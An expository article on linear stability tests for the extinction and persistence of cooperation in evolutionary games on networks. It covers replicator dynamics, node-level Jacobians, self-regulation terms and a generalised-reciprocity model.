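# Linear stability tests for the extinction and the full persistence of cooperation in evolutionary games on networks

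## The game, the network and what a stability test asks

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when each behaviour's success depends on what others do. Individuals earn payoffs from their encounters, and behaviours that earn more become more common, either because their bearers have more offspring or because others imitate them. Much of this work concerns cooperation, which is behaviour that lowers an individual's own fitness and raises someone else's. In the early models, everyone could meet everyone else. Later models place individuals on a network, where each plays only with its neighbours. This makes it much harder to calculate what happens to cooperation, because a network of a hundred players may need a hundred coupled equations.

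Linear stability analysis avoids most of that work. We pick a state of special interest, such as everyone defecting or everyone cooperating, disturb it slightly, and use first derivatives to work out whether the disturbance grows or shrinks. Often the sign of a single number gives the answer, but that answer holds only close to the chosen state.

### Payoffs and the four games

Two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators receive R each (the reward) and two defectors receive P each (the punishment). When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets T (the temptation). Madeo and Mocenni (2018), in *Self-regulation promotes cooperation in social networks*, condense these four numbers into two differences:

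sigma_C = R - T and sigma_D = P - S.

A player facing a cooperator gains sigma_C by cooperating instead of defecting, and a player facing a defector gains sigma_D by defecting instead of cooperating. Either gain can be negative, and their signs divide the games into four types. Most of the example payoffs below come from *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a review of what happens when the field's standard assumptions fail.

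| Game | Payoff ordering | Example (R, S, T, P) | sigma_C | sigma_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 0, 5, 1 | -2 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 3, 1, 5, 0 | -2 | -1 |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 6, 1, 5, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P or R > S > T > P | 1, 0.25, 0.75, 0.01 | 0.25 | -0.24 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best move whatever the other player does, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck at either end of a road blocked by snow. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so the best move is the opposite of the other player's. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a hare apart, and the best move is to match the other. Harmony involves no conflict, and *Cooperation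 on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) includes it only to complete the set, allowing both of the orderings in the table.

The signs hold less information than the payoff orderings because neither difference compares R with P. If T > R, P > S and P > R, the game has the same signs as a prisoner's dilemma, but there is no dilemma because mutual defection is better for both players than mutual cooperation. A test based on sigma_C and sigma_D therefore cannot distinguish the two games.

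The donation game is a special case that recurs throughout the literature. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c. The payoffs are R = b - c, S = -c, T = b and P = 0, so sigma_C = -c and sigma_D = c. Neither difference depends on b, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c against either opponent.

### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population whose members meet at random. Any individual meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 - x, so the average payoffs are

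f_C = xR + (1 - x)S for a cooperator,

f_D = xT + (1 - x)P for a defector.

The population as a whole earns the average of these, x f_C + (1 - x) f_D. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, makes each strategy's share grow, per head, at a rate equal to its advantage over that average:

dx/dt = x[f_C - x f_C - (1 - x) f_D] = x(1 - x)(f_C - f_D).

The payoff difference f_C - f_D equals x(R - T) - (1 - x)(P - S). Putting in the two sigmas gives

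dx/dt = x(1 - x)[(sigma_C + sigma_D)x - sigma_D].

The bracket is the advantage of cooperating over defecting, and its sign determines whether the share of cooperators grows or shrinks. The factor x(1 - x) is zero when everyone defects (x = 0) and when everyone cooperates (x = 1), so a strategy that has vanished cannot return, and both states are rest points in every game. Knowing that a state is a rest point therefore helps very little in predicting whether a population will reach it or stay there.

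Roca and colleagues list the derivation's assumptions: an infinite population, random meetings (or everyone playing everyone), no mutation, and change that is linear in payoff differences. A network violates the assumption about meetings. Many of the update rules used on networks also violate linearity, which makes it easy to mistake an effect of the rule for an effect of the network.

### Reading off the eigenvalues

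To linearise the equation, write g(x) for the bracket and differentiate the whole right-hand side:

(1 - 2x)g(x) + x(1 - x)g'(x).

At either end the second term vanishes, so the derivative is g(0) = -sigma_D at the all-defect state and -g(1) = -sigma_C at the all-cooperate state. With a single variable, this derivative is the eigenvalue, the rate at which a small disturbance grows (if positive) or decays (if negative). A few cooperators among defectors change in number roughly as e^(-sigma_D t), and a few defectors among cooperators roughly as e^(-sigma_C t). A rare cooperator meets almost only defectors, so only the payoffs against defectors count. For a rare defector, only the payoffs against cooperators count.

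Take the prisoner's dilemma in the table, with sigma_C = -2 and sigma_D = 1. The equation becomes

dx/dt = -x(1 - x)(1 + x).

The eigenvalue is -1 at the all-defect state and +2 at the all-cooperate state. If 1% of the population cooperates, about 0.37% still does after one unit of time. If 1% defects, the linear estimate after one unit is 7.4%. The full equation is simple enough here to check the states in between. Its right-hand side is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so the decline in cooperation that the linear test finds near both states happens to occur from every mixed starting point.

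The stag hunt is less obliging. With sigma_C = sigma_D = 1 the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(2x - 1),

and the eigenvalue is -1 at both ends. Both states repel small invasions. Between them, at x = 1/2, lies a third rest point, and it is unstable. A population that starts with 49% cooperators ends with none, while one that starts with 51% ends with nothing else. The set of starting points that lead to a given state is that state's basin of attraction, and here each basin is half of the range.

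In general the boundary lies at sigma_D/(sigma_C + sigma_D). In a stag hunt with sigma_C = 1 and sigma_D = 9, it would lie at 0.9, so full cooperation would pass the stability test, yet cooperation would still collapse from a start of 89% cooperators. The two eigenvalues determine the boundary here because the same two numbers determine the whole equation. This is specific to the well-mixed case. With many players, the basins are regions in a space of many dimensions, and there is generally no such formula.

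In the snowdrift example, the eigenvalues are +1 at full defection and +2 at full cooperation, so both states are unstable and the population settles at one third cooperators. In the harmony game, they are +0.24 and -0.25, so full defection is unstable and full cooperation is stable, the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma.

For the donation game, the equation reduces to dx/dt = -cx(1 - x). The benefit b drops out because cooperators and defectors receive it equally in a well-mixed population, so rare cooperators disappear at rate c however large b is. If a later model yields a condition on the ratio b/c, that condition must come from either the network or the update rule.

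### The network and its Jacobian

The nodes of the graph are players, and its edges join players who interact, called neighbours. Entry (i, j) of the adjacency matrix A is 1 if j is a neighbour of i and 0 otherwise. The degree k_i is the number of neighbours of player i, which equals the sum of row i of A. A complete graph, in which every player is a neighbour of every other, is the finite counterpart of a well-mixed population. In a regular graph, all players have the same degree.

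Each player has a cooperation level x_i between 0 and 1. In the donation game, *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2018) gives player i a payoff of b times the sum of its neighbours' cooperation levels, minus c k_i x_i, where k_i is the number of neighbours. Suppose a hub has three neighbours who have no other contacts, with b = 3 and c = 1. If everyone cooperates, the hub earns 6 and each of the others earns 2. If only the hub cooperates, it loses 3; if only one outer player cooperates, that player loses 1. Payoffs therefore depend on a player's position in the network, which is impossible in the well-mixed equation. They also depend on whether players sum or average their payoffs over their neighbours. With averaging, the hub earns 2 when everyone cooperates, the same as the other players. *A New Mathematical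 Model for Evolutionary Games on Finite Networks of Players* (Madeo and Mocenni, 2013) allows both conventions, along with weighted edges and edges that count for only one of the two players.

With N players, a small disturbance is a list of N small displacements, so the test uses the Jacobian matrix instead of a single derivative. Its entry (i, j) measures how much the rate of change of x_i responds to a small change in x_j. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of displacements that keeps its proportions as it grows or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which it does so.

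Suppose two players are near the all-defect state. Each player's cooperation decays at rate 1 on its own, and also grows at twice the level of the other player's cooperation. The Jacobian then has -1 on the diagonal and 2 off it. If both players' cooperation rises by the same small amount, each grows at rate -1 + 2 = +1, so cooperation increases even though the diagonal entries are negative. The eigenvalues are +1 and -3, and the all-defect state is unstable because the larger one is positive. This is why so many of the tests use a largest eigenvalue.

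Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers. The disturbance then oscillates, and the real part determines whether the oscillations grow or die away. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) shows that the eigenvalues at a fixed point must be real for two-strategy games under the replicator equation on a network.

### When the linear picture can be trusted

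The Hartman-Grobman theorem justifies using the linearised system to test stability near a hyperbolic fixed point. The lecture notes *Continuous-time dynamical systems* define a fixed point as hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has zero real part. In some neighbourhood of such a point, a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries the paths of the true system onto those of the linearised one. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if at least one has a positive real part.

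Another set of notes, *Linearization at equilibrium points* (2007), gives a short direct proof of the stability half. In suitable coordinates, the linear part of the dynamics shrinks the squared distance to the fixed point at a rate proportional to that squared distance. Close enough to the fixed point, the neglected terms are too small to reverse the shrinking. The theorem gives no figure for how close that is.

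The linear test is inconclusive when the eigenvalue is zero. In 1992 Nowak and May published a famous model of cooperation on a lattice, with R = 1, S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. If P is also 0, then sigma_D = 0, the well-mixed equation is dx/dt = (1 - T)x²(1 - x), and the eigenvalue at the all-defect state is zero. Cooperation still dies out, but in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. If T is below 1, cooperation grows instead. The linearisation at x = 0 is the same in both cases because it discards the higher-order terms that determine the outcome.

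Even a conclusive linear stability test describes only what happens near the state tested. A state is locally stable if the system returns to it after any sufficiently small disturbance. It is globally stable if the system reaches it from every starting point in the interior of the state space, where no player is at exactly 0 or 1. The definition excludes the edge because a population that starts at a steady state there stays there. Madeo and Mocenni state that full cooperation may not emerge even if the all-cooperate state is locally stable and the all-defect state is unstable, since another steady state might also attract the population. Proving global stability takes a separate argument, typically based on a quantity that falls along every path until the system reaches the state in question.

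### Two questions, separately answered

Whether a little cooperation dies out among defectors and whether full cooperation survives a little defection are separate questions. The four games already produce every combination of answers: yes and no in the prisoner's dilemma, no and yes in harmony, yes to both in the stag hunt, and no to both in snowdrift.

Stojkoski and colleagues make the same distinction. Their weak requirement is that cooperation escapes extinction, which allows some cooperation to exist somewhere on the network, and their strong requirement is that everyone who is free to change cooperates fully. Between the two thresholds, some players cooperate only partly. Separating the two is still standard practice. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) first maps the parameters for which each uniform state is stable, and then the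 overlap where both are.

How small a disturbance can be depends on the model. If cooperation levels vary continuously, every player can shift by a tiny amount, but if each player must either cooperate or defect, the smallest disturbance is one player switching. *Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2014) uses disturbances of this second kind. In its argument for the all-defect state on a complete graph, the paper starts from exactly one cooperator and checks that everyone defects at the next step.

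### What a node is, and how it changes

"Replicator dynamics on a graph" can refer to several different models. In the simulations that Roca and colleagues review, each node is an individual who either cooperates or defects at any moment. In Madeo and Mocenni (2013), each node contains an infinite population, and a replicator equation for each node governs x_i, the share of cooperators in that population. Stojkoski and colleagues use x_i for an individual's willingness to help, which rises with the individual's accumulated payoff; individuals do not compare themselves with their neighbours. The equation in Cassese (2018), *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, tracks the overall share of cooperators rather than the state of each node, and adds a correction for local competition, obtained by pair approximation.

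The update rules vary just as much. Under the replicator rule, a player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. On a large complete graph, this reproduces the replicator equation, apart from the time scale. Under a Moran-like rule, players copy a neighbour with a probability proportional to its payoff, so they sometimes copy one who earned less than they did. Under unconditional imitation, they always copy the neighbour who earned the most, provided it earned more than they did. Under best response, players work out which strategy would give the highest payoff against their current neighbours, instead of copying one of them.

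The choice of update rule generally doesn't change the outcome in a well-mixed population, but on a network it can reverse a conclusion. Roca and colleagues compared two rules for the snowdrift game on a square lattice where everyone has eight neighbours, with R = 1, P = 0 and S = 2 - T. With unconditional imitation, the lattice raised cooperation above its well-mixed level for temptations T up to about 1.7. With the replicator rule, it did so only up to about 1.15 and lowered cooperation beyond that. A stability condition is therefore specific to a rule as much as to a network. Under unconditional imitation, players jump from one strategy to the other, so there is no derivative to take.

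## One equation per player: why only degrees enter the test

The most direct way to extend the replicator equation to a network is to write one equation for each player. Madeo and Mocenni proposed such a system in a 2013 preprint and published it in *Game Interactions and Dynamics on Networked Populations* (2015). Its right-hand side is smooth, so the linear test applies directly. The test shows that the stability of each uniform state depends only on the game, while the network affects only how fast players approach or leave that state.

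### The equation

In the preprint, where each node is an infinite population of cooperators and defectors, a member of node i plays one randomly drawn member of each neighbouring node, then leaves offspring inside node i in proportion to its payoff. Let p_C and p_D be the expected payoffs of a cooperator and a defector at node i, and let p be the node's average, x_i p_C + (1 - x_i)p_D. After a short time τ the share of cooperators is

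x_i(1 + p_C τ)/(1 + pτ).

Subtracting x_i, dividing by τ and letting τ shrink to zero gives

dx_i/dt = x_i(p_C - p) = x_i(1 - x_i)(p_C - p_D).

Against a single neighbour j, the gain from cooperating is the bracket of the well-mixed equation with x_j in place of x, (sigma_C + sigma_D)x_j - sigma_D. Adding this up over the neighbours gives the node-level replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i(1 - x_i)g_i(x), where g_i(x) = Σ_j A_ij[(sigma_C + sigma_D)x_j - sigma_D].

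Other interpretations of a node give the same equation. Madeo and Mocenni (2018) treat each node as one person who can cooperate to any degree and who shifts x_i in whichever direction raises their own payoff, so g_i is the derivative of i's payoff with respect to x_i. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* starts from a running count of how often each player has used each strategy. Each count grows in proportion to the strategy's payoff, and x_i is cooperation's share of player i's total count.

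A player's incentive to cooperate, g_i, doesn't depend on its neighbours' payoffs or on x_i, how much the player already cooperates. Players respond to what their neighbours do, not to how well they are doing, so high payoffs among neighbouring cooperators don't lead a defector to copy them.

### Why the Jacobian is diagonal

For entry (i, j) of the Jacobian, with j different from i, we differentiate the rate of change of x_i with respect to x_j. Only g_i contains x_j, so

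J_ij = x_i(1 - x_i)(sigma_C + sigma_D)A_ij.

On the diagonal it is the other way round, since only the factor x_i(1 - x_i) contains x_i:

J_ii = (1 - 2x_i)g_i(x).

In any state of pure strategies, every x_i is 0 or 1, so the factor x_i(1 - x_i) is zero for every player and all the off-diagonal entries are zero. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so each player has its own eigenvalue, and a small disturbance to one player's strategy grows or decays independently of the others.

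Near full defection, a small change in a neighbour's cooperation has no first-order effect on player i. Suppose everyone defects, and then player i and a neighbour each start cooperating at a level of 1%. The neighbour's shift changes i's incentive by an amount proportional to 1%. But that incentive is multiplied by x_i(1 - x_i), which is itself about 1%, so the effect on x_i's rate of change is of the order of one part in ten thousand, and a linear approximation drops it. In the offspring account, a node with few cooperators has few parents to produce more, however favourable its surroundings have become, and no cooperators arrive from neighbouring nodes. The two-player example in the previous section behaved differently because the rate of change of each player's cooperation depended directly on the other's level of cooperation.

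It remains to insert the two uniform states. When everyone defects, each neighbour contributes -sigma_D, so g_i = -sigma_D k_i and the eigenvalue is

-sigma_D k_i.

When everyone cooperates, each neighbour contributes sigma_C. The factor 1 - 2x_i is now -1, so the eigenvalue is

-sigma_C k_i.

These are the well-mixed eigenvalues multiplied by the player's degree. The table uses the example payoffs from the previous section and applies to networks in which every player has at least one neighbour.

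| Game | sigma_C, sigma_D | Eigenvalues at all-defect | All-defect state | Eigenvalues at all-cooperate | All-cooperate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | -2, 1 | -k_i | stable | 2k_i | unstable |
| Snowdrift | -2, -1 | k_i | unstable | 2k_i | unstable |
| Stag hunt | 1, 1 | -k_i | stable | -k_i | stable |
| Harmony | 0.25, -0.24 | 0.24k_i | unstable | -0.25k_i | stable |

### What is left for the network to do

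Degrees are positive, so multiplying by a degree cannot change a sign. Every result in the table is therefore the same as for a well-mixed population, whether the network is a ring, a lattice, a random graph or a network with very large hubs.

The speed does change with a player's degree. For the hub with three outer players, in the prisoner's dilemma of the table, the hub's eigenvalue at the all-defect state is -3 and each outer player's is -1. If all four start at 1% cooperation, the linear estimate after one unit of time is 0.05% for the hub and 0.37% for each outer player. Joining the outer players to one another raises their degrees to 3, and then all four return to defection at the hub's speed. Near full cooperation in the original network, the hub abandons cooperation three times as fast as an outer player does.

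The degree k_i appears in the eigenvalues only if players sum their payoffs. If they average over their neighbours instead, k_i drops out and the eigenvalues are -sigma_D and -sigma_C for every player. With summed payoffs and weighted or one-sided edges, k_i becomes the total weight that player i attaches to its games. This weight is still positive, so it doesn't change the signs of the eigenvalues.

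Giving players different payoffs can reverse the result of a stability test. *A Note on the Pure Nash Equilibria for Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Moraes, 2021) gives each player its own payoffs, and so its own sigma_C and sigma_D. If a thousand players face a prisoner's dilemma and one faces a snowdrift game, that player's eigenvalue at the all-defect state is positive, so the state is unstable wherever that player is in the network.

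For the donation game, the eigenvalues are -ck_i at full defection and ck_i at full cooperation. As in the well-mixed case, they do not depend on the benefit b, so putting players on a network is not enough to produce a condition on b/c. The players must also respond to something other than their own gain from switching, such as their neighbours' success or their own accumulated payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the local stability result also holds away from the steady states. Each neighbour's contribution to g_i lies between sigma_C and -sigma_D, both negative, so every player who isn't already at 0 or 1 keeps cooperating less from any starting point. The network therefore does nothing to sustain cooperation under this update rule. Much of the literature credits networks with sustaining cooperation in this game. If that is right, the effect depends on combining the network with particular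 update rules.

### Each eigenvalue is a gain from switching

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. It is strict if any player who changed alone would lose. Player i's payoff is linear in x_i, so g_i is exactly what i would gain by moving from full defection to full cooperation while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, g_i for a defector and -g_i for a cooperator, so each is the payoff that the player would gain by switching.

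All the eigenvalues are therefore negative if and only if the state is a strict Nash equilibrium. *Combining evolutionary games with network formation explains emergence of cooperation in biology* (Mocenni, 2014) states this equivalence for every pure state, and Moraes builds on the version in the 2015 paper.

The equivalence extends to local stability, so in this model a pure state is locally stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. The signs of the eigenvalues determine local stability except when none is positive and at least one is zero. A player i whose eigenvalue is zero is indifferent between the two strategies. If x_i shifts slightly while the other players' values stay the same, player i remains indifferent because g_i does not contain x_i, so x_i stays at its new value. The other players cannot move because they are at exactly 0 or 1. The system therefore does not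 return to the original state, so that state was not locally stable.

This partly explains the table. Full cooperation fails in the prisoner's dilemma because, by the definition of the game, any cooperator would earn more by defecting. A reader can already see this from the payoff matrix, and the linear test adds how fast cooperation collapses.

It also shows why degrees are all that enters. Moraes writes the eigenvalue of a defector with N_C cooperating and N_D defecting neighbours as

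sigma_C N_C - sigma_D N_D,

with the sign reversed for a cooperator. At a uniform state all the neighbours do the same thing, so one of the two counts is zero and the other is the degree. Where cooperators and defectors coexist, it matters who is next to whom.

A pure Nash equilibrium that is not strict can be unstable in games with a zero eigenvalue. In the earlier game with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T below 1, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because both strategies earn nothing against a defector, yet cooperation grows once neighbours cooperate even slightly. This contradicts Mocenni's remark that every pure Nash equilibrium is at least Lyapunov stable, meaning that paths starting close to it stay close.

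If T is 1.5 instead, cooperation can only fall, but it need not fall to zero. For example, if two neighbours with no other contacts start at 99% and 1% cooperation, the ratio of (1 - x_1) to (1 - x_2) stays constant, so the first player is still at about 98.99% when the second reaches 0. The first player then has no reason to change, because its partner only defects. Madeo and Mocenni used these payoffs in the preprint's prisoner's dilemma simulations, some of which ended with cooperators still present. Cooperation can survive here because P equals S, not because the network protects it. If P is even slightly larger than S, cooperation dies out on every network.

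### A game against oneself

In a true prisoner's dilemma, the node-level equation gives cooperation no way to survive. In 2018 Madeo and Mocenni responded by changing the player instead of the network. They add a term that depends on the player's own cooperation level:

dx_i/dt = x_i(1 - x_i)[g_i(x) - β_i f(x_i)], where f(x_i) = (sigma_C + sigma_D)x_i - sigma_D.

The function f is what a single neighbour contributes to g_i, with x_j replaced by x_i. It is the incentive that player i would have against an opponent exactly as cooperative as i. It represents a virtual game that people play against themselves, in which they consider what a strategy would bring them if their opponent used it too. The weight β_i measures the strength of this self-regulation relative to the neighbours' influence, and β_i = 0 restores the original equation.

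*The role of self-loops and link removal in evolutionary games on networks* (Madeo, Mocenni and colleagues, 2019) treats such self-games as self-loops, edges that join a player to itself. The new term is then a loop of weight -β_i. A loop appears on the diagonal of the adjacency matrix, so the Jacobian should still be diagonal at pure states, with k_i - β_i in place of k_i.

Differentiating confirms it. The off-diagonal entries are unchanged, because f contains no x_j. The diagonal entry is now

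J_ii = (1 - 2x_i)[g_i(x) - β_i f(x_i)] - β_i x_i(1 - x_i)(sigma_C + sigma_D),

and its last part vanishes when x_i is 0 or 1. At the all-defect state g_i = -sigma_D k_i and f(0) = -sigma_D, so the eigenvalue is

-sigma_D(k_i - β_i).

At the all-cooperate state g_i = sigma_C k_i and f(1) = sigma_C. With the factor of -1, the eigenvalue is

-sigma_C(k_i - β_i).

In a prisoner's dilemma, sigma_C is negative and sigma_D is positive. At full cooperation, player i's eigenvalue is negative when β_i exceeds k_i, and the state is locally stable if this holds for every player. At full defection, player i's eigenvalue is positive when β_i exceeds k_i, and a single such player makes the state unstable. The signs now depend on the network, but only through each player's degree, the number of neighbours they have.

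In the earlier example of a hub with three outer players, both uniform states are unstable if everyone has β = 2. Each outer player has one neighbour, so its eigenvalue is +1 at full defection and -2 at full cooperation. The hub has three neighbours, so its eigenvalues are -1 and +2 respectively. The outer players therefore start cooperating when everyone defects, and the hub starts defecting when everyone cooperates. Raising β to 4 satisfies the condition for the hub too, so full cooperation becomes stable. In general, a common β has to exceed the smallest degree to destabilise full defection and the largest degree to stabilise full cooperation, and these two degrees are far apart on a network with big hubs.

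The hub's resistance follows from summing payoffs over neighbours while counting the self-game only once. If payoffs are averaged instead, the same algebra gives the threshold β_i > 1 for every player, which again does not depend on degree.

Local stability does not rule out other outcomes. In *Self-regulation versus social influence for promoting cooperation on networks* (2020), Madeo and Mocenni show that every interior starting point leads to full cooperation under the stronger condition β_i > ρk_i, where ρ is the larger of |sigma_C|/sigma_D and its inverse.

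### Does the term explain cooperation or assume it?

The 2018 paper presents the self-regulated equation as able to explain how cooperation emerges in a social network. The mathematics is sound and the stated eigenvalues are correct. Whether they explain the emergence of cooperation depends on what the new term represents, and the sign in front of that term needs closer examination.

In the game against oneself, the function f holds the imagined opponent's strategy fixed and measures whether the player would gain by changing its own. In a prisoner's dilemma the player gains by defecting, so the self-game pulls towards defection, just as the neighbours do. Cooperation comes from the minus sign, which reverses this pull. This differs from the familiar argument that mutual cooperation pays when an opponent copies whatever the player does. In the donation game, a player matched with an exact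 copy earns (b - c)x_i, which rises with x_i, but f does not let the opponent's strategy change with the player's.

The donation game shows it most plainly. There f = -c and g_i = -ck_i, and the whole equation becomes

dx_i/dt = c(β_i - k_i)x_i(1 - x_i).

Neither the neighbours' behaviour nor the benefit b remains in each player's equation. A player moves towards full cooperation if β_i is larger than k_i and towards full defection if it is smaller. A player with β_i larger than k_i would therefore keep cooperating even if b were smaller than c and everyone were worse off for it. This is hard to interpret as concern for the common good or as insight into the advantages of mutual cooperation.

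If β_i exceeds k_i for every player, the factor k_i - β_i is always negative and every stability result in the table reverses. In the harmony game, where cooperating is the best move whatever the others do, strong self-regulation makes full cooperation unstable and full defection stable. The self-regulation term resists incentives in either direction, and it promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because the incentives there favor defection. Madeo and Mocenni proved their 2018 theorems only for the prisoner's dilemma, and later analyzed the stag hunt and the snowdrift game separately in *Consensus towards Partially Cooperative Strategies in Self-Regulated Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2021).

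Madeo and Mocenni acknowledge part of this. The 2020 paper motivates the term with a line from *Science* that humans "seem to have an innate tendency to cooperate", even against their rational self-interest. It also shows that a self-regulating player is effectively still playing a prisoner's dilemma when β_i is below k_i/ρ, but a harmony game when β_i is above ρk_i. So in the range where the theory guarantees full cooperation, the players no longer face a dilemma. Their material payoffs haven't changed, though. With β = 4, the hub in the example would still earn 6 more by defecting. The 2018 paper accordingly calls full cooperation a Nash equilibrium of the complete game, which includes the self-game. Full cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma between neighbours.

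An explanation would also need to account for where β_i comes from. In these models it is a fixed number, which players do not inherit, learn or lose when it reduces their payoff. The 2020 paper suggests that self-regulation places a burden on players roughly proportional to β, but the equation leaves this out. If β_i could evolve, it might well fall to zero, since a player who resists the temptation to defect earns less than one who gives in.

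Still, the model does more than restate its assumption. If people have such a resistance, the eigenvalues determine how strong it must be and which players will give way first, namely the best-connected ones. Between k_i/ρ and ρk_i, a player's behaviour can depend on what the neighbours do, which the model does not assume. Data could contradict these claims, provided someone measures β independently of the cooperation it is supposed to produce.

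In *Modeling pluralism and self-regulation explains the emergence of cooperation in networked societies* (2021), Madeo, Salvatore and colleagues divided the populations of 22 regions in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom into five cultural groups. They set each group's β from a survey measure of "civicness", the value people place on civic rules. They used two other survey measures to set how much groups favour their own members in their payoffs and in their choice of contacts. They then compared simulated cooperation with how much people in each region say they trust others, and found an average correlation of 0.93. When they gave every group the same civicness and the same in-group favouritism, the correlation fell to -0.22.

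The difference is striking, but it is weak evidence about β. The control equalised two parameters at once, so it cannot show which of them caused the difference. The study characterises the group with the highest civicness score, 0.90, by generalised distrust and hopelessness. Italy, where that group is generally largest, has the lowest simulated cooperation, although strong self-regulation on its own should have raised cooperation. The 22 regions also cluster by country, so they amount to something closer to four independent observations than to 22. And a correlation across regions, however high, doesn't test whether individuals start to cooperate when β_i passes k_i. For now the threshold is a theorem about players who already have a reason to resist defection, and the model doesn't explain where that reason comes from.

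## The extinction test when cooperation follows accumulated payoff

In the model of Stojkoski and colleagues, a player who receives help becomes more helpful to others, so the benefit b matters, unlike in the donation game under the node-level replicator equation. Their test for extinction uses the largest eigenvalue of the payoff Jacobian. The test is correct as a local test, but the published proof works only in special cases, and ordinary linearisation cannot replace that proof.

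### Helping anyone after being helped

The players follow generalised reciprocity, the rule of helping anyone if someone has helped you. *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation* (Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which every player asks one randomly chosen neighbour for help in each round. A neighbour j agrees with probability x_j, in which case j loses c and the asker gains b. Players don't have to remember who helped whom. Each player i only keeps a running total Y_i of all its payoffs so far, which might represent health, wealth or a battery's charge, and x_i rises with that total.

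On average, player i earns

y_i = b × (mean cooperation level of i's neighbours) - c z_i x_i, where z_i = Σ_j A_ij/k_j.

Since neighbour j asks i with probability 1/k_j, z_i is the expected number of requests to i per round. It is large for a player whose neighbours have few other people to ask.

The 2018 model generalises this to y_i(x) = b_i(x) - c_i(x_i). The benefit b_i never falls when another player cooperates more, the cost c_i rises with i's own cooperation, and both are zero when everyone defects. Some players are fixed defectors, whose cooperation stays at 0 whatever their payoff. The model adds two conditions to make the game a social dilemma. Beyond some point, cooperating more raises a player's cost by more than it raises that player's own benefit. Cooperating more also always raises the total benefit to all players by at least as much as the cost, and by strictly more when everyone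 defects.

### From rounds to a differential equation

Any increasing function from payoff to cooperation will do, but the logistic function x_i = 1/(1 + e^(-Y_i)) gives the simplest equation. Its slope is x_i(1 - x_i). If a round adds y_i to the total, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

x_i(t + 1) ≈ x_i(t) + x_i(t)[1 - x_i(t)]y_i(x(t)),

and treating a round as a short stretch of time turns this into

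dx_i/dt = x_i(1 - x_i)y_i(x).

The Taylor step assumes that one round's payoff is too small to move a player far along the logistic curve. From x_i = 0.5, a payoff of 0.2 raises cooperation to 0.550 under both the exact rule and the approximation. A payoff of 2 raises it to 0.88 under the exact rule, while the approximation gives 1. The error is small near the all-defect state, where all payoffs are close to zero.

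The equation has the same form as the node-level replicator equation, but with the player's payoff y_i in place of the gain from switching, g_i, so a defector surrounded by cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma now starts to cooperate because its payoff is high.

### The test and an example

Let Q be the payoff Jacobian at the all-defect state, restricted to the players who are not fixed defectors. Its entry Q_ij is the change in i's payoff per unit increase in j's cooperation. According to Stojkoski and colleagues, cooperation dies out if the largest eigenvalue of Q is negative.

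The off-diagonal entries of Q are never negative, because nobody loses from another player's cooperation. It therefore makes sense to speak of a largest eigenvalue even though Q may not be symmetric. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, states the Perron-Frobenius theorem for non-negative matrices whose network is strongly connected, meaning that a directed path leads from any node to any other. Such a matrix has a positive real eigenvalue at least as large in magnitude as all the others, with an eigenvector whose entries are all positive. Adding a large enough constant to each diagonal entry of Q makes the matrix non-negative and shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount, so the eigenvalue of Q with the largest real part is real.

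The paper's main example mixes two activities. With probability ε, a round is a public goods game. Each player hosts one production process and takes part in those of its neighbours, splitting its contribution x_i equally among all k_i + 1 of them. Each process multiplies what it receives by α and gives the whole output to one random participant. In the remaining rounds, each player gives up 1 with probability x_i so that a random neighbour receives α. The efficiency α is the benefit produced per unit contributed.

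In this example Q = αM - I, where I is the identity matrix and M_ij is the average share of j's contribution that reaches i before the multiplication by α. The test becomes

α < 1/λ_max(M).

If there are no fixed defectors, every contribution goes to a player included in M, so each column of M adds up to 1 and λ_max is 1. Extinction would then require α < 1, which is impossible in a dilemma because the game is a dilemma only if α > 1. Extinction is also ruled out for the whole class of dilemmas in the paper, because without fixed defectors the second dilemma condition makes every column sum of Q positive, so the largest eigenvalue is positive too.

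Fixed defectors raise the threshold because they take help and pass nothing on. Suppose five players are all neighbours and two of them are fixed defectors. In donation rounds, half of what a reciprocator gives goes to other reciprocators, so λ_max = 1/2 and cooperation dies out if α is below 2. In public goods rounds, three of the five participants are reciprocators, including the contributor, so λ_max = 3/5 and the threshold is about 1.67. With an equal mixture of the two kinds of round, the threshold is about 1.82.

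### A Jacobian full of zeros

The matrix Q is not the Jacobian of the dynamics. To get that, we differentiate x_i(1 - x_i)y_i(x) with respect to x_j, which gives

x_i(1 - x_i) ∂y_i/∂x_j, plus (1 - 2x_i)y_i if i = j.

At the all-defect state, x_i and y_i are both zero, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero, whatever the benefit, the cost or the network. The Hartman-Grobman theorem therefore does not apply, and the linear test is inconclusive for every game in the class.

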